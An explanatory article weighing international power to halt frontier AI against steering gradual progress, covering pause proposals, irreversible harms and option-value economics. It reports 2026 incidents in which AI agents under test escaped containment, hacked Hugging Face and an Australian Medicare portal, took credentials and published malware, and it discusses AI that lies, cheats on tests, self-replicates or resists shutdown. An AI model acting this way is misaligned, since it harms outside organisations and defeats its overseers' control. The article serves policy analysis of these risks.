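# Irreversible harm and the case for international institutions that can halt frontier AI, weighed against steering gradual progress

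## What halting, pausing and steering AI development mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of building its successors. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do that work. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and many of the companies' staff have argued over whether anyone should be able to make these companies stop. Some argue that advanced AI could do irreversible harm, meaning damage that no society could undo, and that the world therefore needs international institutions that can stop frontier development before such harm occurs. Their opponents reply that capability grows gradually enough for people to notice problems, fix them and carry on, and that a power to stop AI would have its own dangers and drawbacks.

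Both positions depend on what exactly would stop. Building an AI model is a long industrial process, and an order to stop would work very differently at different stages.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where the work could stop

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To make one, a developer needs chips, data and algorithms. The chips are specialised processors, housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. The data is mostly text and computer code, and increasingly also includes problems with answers that software can check. The algorithms are the design of the network and the method for training it.

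A training run combines these inputs. In pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. After trillions of words, engineers train the network further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on tasks such as coding where a program can score the result. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in all this training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is estimated to have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After training, the developer tests the model, usually uses it internally, and later sells access to it.

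Chips are the easiest place to intervene. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them tie their limits to training compute. More compute tends to bring more capability, and it comes from physical goods with a concentrated supply chain, which inspectors can find, count and withhold. EU law already treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying "systemic risk", and the treaty proposals would start regulating at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, however, because better algorithms let smaller training runs reach the same capability, and regulators can't impound algorithms as they can chips.

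Under several of the proposals, an authority could also step in after training and use test results to decide whether a developer may continue or release the model. But the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, for the view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Public release is the last point of control, and it may come too late. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recounts that in July 2026 copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A ban on release would not have prevented this. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order can recover the copies.

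### Four terms

A halt is an enforced stop to AI development beyond a stated limit, with no end date fixed in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the word broadly, to mean a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems. The moratorium would last until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. That requirement is an exit condition, a test that must be met before the halt is relaxed.

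A pause is a halt meant to be temporary. The two can be similar in practice, because a pause that lasts until a research problem is solved may go on for decades.

Pacing means limiting how fast capability advances without stopping it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and expects that progress "will still seem fast". Steering means letting development continue while correcting problems through experience with systems in use, safety research, law and adaptation.

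Suppose governments limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a halt, nobody could exceed that limit until the exit condition was met. Under pacing, the limit might rise on a schedule. Under steering, there would be no limit, but a developer whose model caused damage would face lawsuits, new testing requirements and the loss of customers.

Halting, pausing and steering are not sharply distinct. IFP considers "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies, and warns that the word could become a euphemism for pausing without good verification (ways for parties to check each other's compliance). If inspectors cannot tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one, they can only enforce a crude limit that covers both.

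### "Stop now" and "be able to stop"

Wanting frontier AI development to stop today is different from wanting the world to be able to stop it if necessary. A person can support having that ability while opposing any stop at present. Over three years, the centre of the public debate has moved from calls for a stop to calls for the ability to stop.

This round of the dispute began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a pause that was "public and verifiable". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request was narrow and would allow other AI research and the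 use of products already on the market to continue. Critics said that a pause would hold back innovation and give an advantage to anyone who ignored it. The labs did not pause. In 2025 the institute called for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and critics said that the text lacked details.

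On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Their evidence came largely from Anthropic's own records. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark caution that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it does not translate into faster training of real models. They also concede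 that people are still much better at choosing which problems are worth working on.

Anthropic asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It says a credible pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped, and an agreement specifying what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expects that, if such a system existed, it would slow or pause when its rivals verifiably did the same. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, thought the company was promoting an option it did not plan to use, with its stock market listing in mind. He may be right about the motive, but the case for building the option does not depend on Anthropic's sincerity.

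*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. An early copy lists 1,171 signers, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But by one count the signers made up only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its lab DeepMind.

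News coverage often blurred the request. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as "urging an industrywide pause" in June, and a CNN wire story, published by 6abc as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the July letter as a demand to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the distinction made the letter possible, since people could sign without agreeing that it was time to act. The comments he collected support this. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary but that having no plan for it would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. Another OpenAI signer said he was against stopping altogether. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from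 AI, called the statement soft-pedalling because it describes what he considers a large chance of destroying civilisation as an outcome that "is not guaranteed".

Asking only for the ability to halt AI development, rather than for a halt now, has strong appeal when the facts are uncertain, because it keeps the choice open until more is known (a benefit called option value). But someone has to build the monitoring, and whoever controls it gains power over an industry.

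IFP took up that problem in August 2026, when it assessed the employees' letter. It identified three claims in the letter, namely that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace development is a good response. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but much less for any particular estimate of how far automation would speed up AI progress as a whole. It judged the risks plausible and hard to measure. It was most critical of the remedy, and proposed its own version of pacing. Experts would specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, to defences, or to putting existing AI to wider use. Capability might still improve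 much faster than it does today. IFP also wanted any early policy to target only serious and irreversible harms, to have few downsides if the risks never materialise, and to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

### The argument from irreversible harm

The case for an international power to stop runs as follows:

1. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause are permanent.
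2. They may arrive before people understand the systems well enough to prevent them.
3. No single company or state can stop frontier development by stopping its own work.
4. Therefore the world needs an international power to stop it, and needs that power before the harms occur.

The worst permanent harms have no known past case, so the evidence that they are possible consists of explanations of how they could happen. IFP gives three. AI could help attackers, for instance with engineered viruses, faster than defenders can respond. People could lose control of an AI system, so that they can no longer correct it or shut it down. A company or government could gain so much power from AI that others cannot check it. Experts disagree widely about how likely the extreme versions are.

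There is better data on whether understanding will lag behind capability, but it conflicts. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. In August, IFP still used seven months and noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Evidence on research judgement is also mixed. Anthropic had models propose the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's proposal 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The July break-out at OpenAI is stronger evidence that understanding will lag than any of these figures,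 because a leading developer's safeguards failed on a model it was still testing.

The claim that no one can stop alone is about incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a standard problem in game theory, in which each lab gains by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed. Anthropic's history fits this account. In 2023 it promised to halt work that might be dangerous, but it loosened the pledge in 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. A company can still suspend its own projects, though not anyone else's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the July incident that his company had partly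 done so. It is less clear how many parties a stop would need, though Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if governments can build such a power, developers and states would obey it, and it would not do comparable damage itself. Favaro and Clark point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can verify limits on complex technology, but they admit that such regimes took decades to build and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

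### The argument for steering

The opposing case has the same shape:

1. Capability advances in steps small enough that failures appear first in systems too weak to do permanent harm.
2. Companies, governments and users can learn from those failures and correct them before the next step.
3. Much of that learning comes only from building and using the systems, so a stop would interrupt it.
4. Stopping has heavy costs of its own.
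5. Therefore development should continue, with limits only on activities that prove dangerous.

Someone who favors steering gradual progress can accept that permanent harms are possible and that no company can stop alone. Their main disagreement with people who want institutions that can halt AI development is whether smaller failures will come early enough, and people will learn enough from them, to prevent an irreversible one.

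Epoch's steady trend supports the claim that progress is gradual. So does a point that Favaro and Clark make against their own thesis. Speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck to the parts that have not sped up, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where staff cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. Similarly, no amount of intelligence can shorten the decades it takes to learn the effects of using a drug for that long. These bottlenecks limit how fast AI changes the world, but they are weaker evidence about how fast a dangerous capability can appear inside a laboratory. IFP treats Claude Mythos as a marked jump in cyber capability, which challenges the expectation that capabilities will advance in small steps.

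Mythos is also a test of whether correction can keep up. In its first weeks of defensive use, it found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them fast enough became the hard part. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. In August, it estimated that this left the United States roughly four months to prepare before Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos. Steering succeeds here if defenders patch in time, and if they are too late, people can usually still repair the breached systems.

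The point about learning through use is a serious objection to a moratorium that covers deployment. It is a weaker objection to a cap on new training runs, because engineers could still study, repair and apply the models they already have.

Among the drawbacks of stopping, IFP lists slower economic growth, delayed cures and the possibility that a frightened public will push through a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres. Anthropic adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. That risk depends on whether the halt binds everyone, so it is an argument against a unilateral or poorly enforced halt and for one that other countries can verify.

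## Which AI harms could not be undone

The case for a halt starts from the claim that some AI harms are permanent. That claim covers at least six harms, which differ in severity and in what would make them permanent.

Some harms are irreversible in principle, either because nothing would be left to restore or because nobody who wanted to restore what was lost would have the power to do so. Other harms are reversible but expensive to reverse. A country that loses its electricity grid to a cyberattack suffers badly, but its engineers know how to build another one.

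### Extinction

The clearest irreversible harm is human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt frontier AI and describes how a superintelligence could kill everyone. Developers do not write an AI system's goals, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Training nevertheless produces systems that pursue goals over longer and longer tasks. If one of them became far more capable than people while pursuing something its developers never intended, it might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival.

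Nothing could reverse human extinction, so the disagreement is entirely about how likely it is. Scher and colleagues do not try to settle that. They point out that current models cheat on tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent both. This is good evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended goals, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, which is evidence only of what researchers believe. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

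### Disempowerment by AI that nobody can shut down

People might also survive but permanently lose control of AI. Today an operator can stop an AI system by cutting its power or deleting its weights. An AI could resist by running copies on machines its operators do not control, making itself too useful to switch off, or disabling anyone who tried. People could then regain control only by defeating a system more capable than they are.

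The AI might still break down, come into conflict with another AI or hand control back, but survivors could not bring any of this about, so this harm counts as irreversible in principle. Scher and colleagues think the scenario would plausibly end in extinction anyway. It requires abilities that no AI has yet demonstrated, above all the ability to keep winning against organised human opposition.

### AI copies running beyond anyone's reach

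A less extreme possibility is that copies of an AI system spread across the internet and nobody can remove them all. To spread this way, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) would have to obtain a model's weights, find computers to run them on, install a working copy and keep it running after the computers' owners noticed it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on steps like these. The models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tasks as "simplified" self-replication, and the institute thinks models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computing resources. Transformer also notes that AISI had no evidence of a model trying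 to replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the results come from controlled tests and are neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. But the results compare models from 2023 and 2025, so they leave out everything released since.

If copies did spread, server owners could delete the ones they found, and large models need expensive chips that are hard to hide in quantity. The clean-up would succeed only if defenders found copies faster than the copies multiplied. AISI expects the consequences to range from something like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and warns that they "may be especially difficult to reverse". A few weak copies that survived on forgotten servers would be a nuisance. The harm would be irreversible in principle only if the copies could defeat every attempt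 to remove them, which would be the loss of control described above.

### Published model weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in principle, because no later order can recover every copy. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model, including to remove its safety training.

The damage from publishing a model depends on what the model can do. If it is good at finding software vulnerabilities, defenders can patch them, and after a few years the model will be out of date. If it could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, publication would be much worse, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to distribute than software patches, and deaths in the meantime could not be undone.

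Publishing model weights also has benefits that a ban would give up. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in those records outside the company.

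### Entrenched rule by a small group

AI could help a small group take power and keep it indefinitely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains that governments' dependence on people normally prevents this. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and most governments also need taxpayers and officials. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can use their own judgement, and a government that mistreats too many people risks a coup or an uprising.

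AI could weaken all of these checks. AI-run businesses could supply the revenue, AI systems could do the officials' work, and automated surveillance and weapons could break up protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison makes the direction of the effect believable, but rentier states still rely on human soldiers and police, so they cannot show what would happen if rulers no longer needed them.

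Rulers would still die, quarrel among themselves and face pressure from abroad, and any of these might bring down a regime confined to one country. To rule permanently, the group would probably need a reliable way of handing power to successors, and either worldwide reach or a lead in AI that no other state could match. If its AI systems stopped obeying it, the group would lose control along with everyone else.

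### Slow dependence on AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending. If AI did most of the work better and more cheaply, employers would have less reason to pay people, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. The paper's main argument does not depend on a power grab, a sudden jump in capability or an AI that disobeys anyone.

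People could lose their say in what happens without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets AI make decisions quickly, and a state that relies on human analysts and soldiers worries about falling behind its rivals. Students see less point in learning skills that AI will soon have, which makes people even easier to replace. People might remain rich for a long time as they lose influence, and strong economic growth could make the loss hard to notice. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

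Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Fixing the economy this way would make democracy more fragile. They call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Their suggestions include measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, limiting AI's influence and strengthening human control over important institutions.

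In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) replies that people in this scenario are strangely passive. As he reads it, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and there is no serious conflict or organised opposition. He argues that societies respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly set off a political upheaval long before AI could take over, and the trend might then split, reverse or speed up.

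This is a fair objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it does not show that opposition would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion against it. Strikes, tax revolts and mass protests work because someone needs the protesters' labour, money or obedience, and in this scenario that need gradually disappears. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, when the harm is still small and people are least worried about it.

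For much of the process, the harm can still be reversed, though with difficulty. A company can rehire people, and a legislature can reserve certain decisions for them. Reversal gets harder as people lose skills and institutions reorganise around AI, and at some point those who want to go back may no longer have the power to make it happen. A halt would help by keeping AI from becoming good enough to replace people in nearly every role, but it would not end dependence on the AI already in use.

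### Which harms support a halt

The table grades the six harms. The grades are rough, and the first two rest on arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

| Harm | Severity | Permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Total | Irreversible in principle |
| Disempowerment by AI that nobody can shut down | Nearly total | Irreversible in principle |
| Entrenched rule by a small group | Very high, though most people would probably survive | Possibly irreversible in principle, if the rulers no longer need human support |
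| Slow dependence on AI | Mild at first, potentially very high | Expensive to reverse, and perhaps impossible in the end |
| AI copies beyond anyone's reach | From nuisance to serious | Expensive to reverse, unless the copies can defeat removal |
| Published model weights | Depends on what the model can do | The publication is irreversible in principle, but much of the damage is repairable |

Only harms that are both permanent and large enough to end humanity's ability to recover could justify a halt. Permanence alone is not enough. No country has banned driving, even though every fatal car accident does irreversible harm.

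Scher and colleagues divide harms in nearly the same way. They think humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, war, misuse of AI and extreme concentrations of power. They say a halt is "primarily motivated" by the danger of AI taking over, although it would reduce the other risks too. But they sort harms by whether humanity would survive, not whether it could recover. People could survive under a worldwide dictatorship for centuries without being able to end it, so entrenched rule should rank higher than they place it. The risk of such a dictatorship is also an awkward argument for a halt, since they admit their treaty would open some routes to authoritarian rule.

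The remaining harms have narrower remedies than a halt. Developers can keep dangerous weights private without stopping their research, server owners can remove unwanted copies, and governments can limit police and military use of AI. When a remedy fails, people can still pay for repairs and try something else. After extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could do either, so the case for a halt rests mainly on those two harms.

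The closest thing to a test of whether people would catch such a danger in time came in 2026, when AI agents acted on other organisations' computers without permission and people had to notice and fix what the agents had done.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another outside service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials.

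Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, but OpenAI took longer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, and the company linked that alarm to the intrusion the next day. But in late May, one of its teams had already seen agents getting onto the internet without permission. Axios reports that on 27 June on-call staff looked into an alert about related activity and decided that the test could continue.

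Hugging Face repaired the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model chiefly responsible and delayed some training. But nobody could restore the secrecy of the private test data that some agents had copied into a public dataset, where others could have seen it.

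The Australian case was smaller and took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept any access. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

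The government's systems had missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and that a minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. At a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

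After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found six that had reached the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The testers had mistakenly told the models that they had no internet access. At one organisation, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. At a security company, it took credentials and used them to gain further access. At the third, it broke into an online application. Malicious software that Claude published during one test also ran on 15 real systems.

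The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. By 30 July it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, but no one had yet told the third. Neither of the two had noticed anything, and repairs at both were still under way.

### Whether correction worked

People who favour steering can take some comfort from this. No deaths were reported, no AI system escaped permanently, and most of the known damage could be fixed by changing passwords and rebuilding machines. One company's disclosure prompted another to search its own records, and both tightened their safeguards. Defenders also had AI, and Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council in September, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI" (The Business Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow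 more powerful*).

The models' own behaviour may also be improving. In the Anthropic incidents, the oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic warns against reading much into this because the models faced different situations that were not designed for comparison.

The slow detection is less reassuring. OpenAI saw early signs and misjudged them, and in the Australian and Anthropic cases the victims learned of the break-ins from the companies whose models were responsible, long after the agents had finished. The damage stayed small largely because the agents were looking for test answers and statistics. An AI trying to establish itself on outside computers could have done a great deal in 83 days. The incidents also weaken one of AISI's reassurances. Earlier models were bad at getting into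 outside computers and staying there, but OpenAI's agents managed it at Hugging Face for several days.

All these models were running without the full safeguards that companies put on released products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did, but developers test new models because they do not yet know what the models can do, so a dangerous ability is likely to appear first in a test, where safeguards are weakest. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some of the rule-breaking, which better-sealed test environments would not fix.

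How worrying the incidents are therefore depends on the kind of harm. Finding stolen data or damaged servers weeks late is bad but tolerable, because the repairs still work. Extinction and permanent loss of control cannot be repaired, so someone would have to notice the danger beforehand, which people failed to do in 2026. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, successful clean-ups after incidents like these are weak evidence that people could stop a much stronger system in time.

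## Why irreversibility favours keeping the ability to stop

Nobody knows whether building far more capable AI would lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control. People could not repair such harm afterwards, but if the danger turned out not to be real, they would have lost years of benefits for nothing by holding back. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, at first in disputes over forests. They found that when people must choose between a permanent step and one they can change later, and better information is on its way, the changeable step has extra value, called option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

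### How option value works

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a government deciding whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. The government does not know how much people will value the forest in future, but it will know more later. If it keeps the forest this year, it can still allow logging next year, but it no longer has that choice once the forest is cleared.

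Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument with two periods. A planner chooses in the first period and learns the values at the start of the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cleared land will be worth 60 in the second period, and that the standing forest will be worth either 20 or 90, with equal chances. The forest is worth 55 on average, so a planner who looked only at averages would clear it. A planner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 90 and clear it if it turns out to be worth 20, so she gets 75 on average. Waiting therefore has an option value of 15, and she should log at once only if logging would earn at least 15 more in the first period than the standing forest would.

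In general, if P is the later value of preserving and D the later value of developing,

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what a planner can expect if she chooses after learning the values, and the second is what she can expect if she chooses before. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it and do no worse. The result also does not require her to dislike risk.

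Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion using the example of a plan to build a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. These early proofs covered all-or-nothing choices, and the result is less secure when a planner can choose how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

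In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle: when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he compares this to paying for the right to buy a share at a fixed price within six months, which can be worth the money even if the buyer never uses it. Regulators can take precautions instead of paying cash. Sunstein cites Judge Richard Posner's argument that modest cuts in greenhouse gases now would make it cheaper to slow or stop global warming later.

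With AI, governments could gain such an option by halting development now or by building the ability to halt it later. Posner's proposal is closer to the latter, since he wants countries to spend something now so that stronger action remains possible. But the option would be worth little to a government that could not enforce a stop.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from AI. Suppose the next generation of AI has a probability p = 0.05 of being dangerous. If it is safe, it brings a benefit B = 10. Waiting reduces this benefit by c = 1, to 9. If it is dangerous and developers go ahead, it causes a permanent loss L = 100. If it is dangerous and developers wait, s is the chance that people discover the danger during the wait and a stop then holds. If the stop holds, society neither gains nor loses anything.

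The average result of going ahead now is

(1 − p)B − pL = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

and the average result of waiting is

(1 − p)(B − c) − p(1 − s)L = 8.55 − 5(1 − s).

The table also shows what happens if people could repair the harm, so that it cost 10 instead of 100.

| Choice | Permanent loss (L = 100) | Repairable loss (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Wait, with a danger always found and stopped (s = 1) | 8.55 | 8.55 |
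| Wait, with a danger found and stopped half the time (s = 0.5) | 6.05 | 8.3 |
| Wait, with a danger never found and stopped (s = 0) | 3.55 | 8.05 |

If the loss can be repaired, going ahead is better than waiting, even when waiting would catch every danger, but if the loss is permanent, waiting with a reliable stop is almost twice as good as going ahead. Both columns assume the same chance of danger, the same benefit and the same value lost by waiting, so irreversibility alone changes which option is better.

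Irreversibility favours keeping the ability to stop because it makes the loss bigger. Waiting would be just as attractive if the harm could be repaired at a cost of 100 as it is when a loss of 100 is permanent. Sunstein likewise describes irreversibility as an amplifier of serious harm.

In the bottom row, nobody finds the danger or nobody can enforce a stop, so society loses from the delay and still suffers the harm. Waiting beats going ahead only if s, the chance of finding the danger multiplied by the chance that a stop then holds, is above 0.19. If testers have a 50% chance of finding the danger and the stop has a 30% chance of holding, s is only 0.15, and society would do better to go ahead. Good safety tests and a well-enforced treaty are therefore of little use without each other.

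The same calculation gives a value for building the ability to stop. If new institutions raised s from 0.1 to 0.6, society's best choice would change from going ahead, worth 4.5, to waiting, worth 6.55. The institutions would therefore be worth up to 2.05, about a fifth of the technology's whole benefit, even though there is a 95% chance that the technology is safe.

This argument cannot persuade someone who thinks the danger is remote, because the break-even value of s, (1 − p)c/(pL), rises as p falls. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.05, s would have to exceed 0.99, which no real institution could promise. If p is 0.10, s only has to exceed 0.09. Two people can therefore accept every step of the argument and still disagree about what to do because they estimate p differently.

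They might also object to putting a number on extinction at all. Sunstein identifies a second meaning of irreversible harm, the loss of something unique, such as a species, that people do not value on the same scale as money. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable. If L were infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion danger would justify waiting, however much we gave up by waiting, and the calculation could not guide anyone. But his distinction is a good reason to treat L = 100 as an illustration of the argument rather than a valuation of extinction.

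### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The example treats going ahead as a single step and assumes that people learn only while they wait. In practice, companies build and release AI in stages and learn from each one. Economists who have modelled this disagree about how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about where the learning comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled a new technology that spreads through many sectors of the economy while society learns about its risks. They found that the best path of adoption is gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. A more powerful technology offers more, but adopting it before its dangers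 are known puts more at risk. Companies left to themselves would not follow the best path, because they do not bear all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman found that a uniform rule for every sector would help but would generally not be enough to correct this.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the best rate of adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they can learn only by watching AI in real use, delaying adoption postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harms, so faster adoption is generally the better policy. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal Economic Policy, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head".

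Gans's argument works best when people can reverse the adoption of AI. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style essay against pausing, he accepts that the consequences of AI may be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. His case for speed also assumes that someone can act on what the experiments reveal. A regulator who discovers a serious harm early but cannot stop it gains little from the discovery. The ability to stop is therefore valuable to people who want to learn by doing as well as to people who want to wait.

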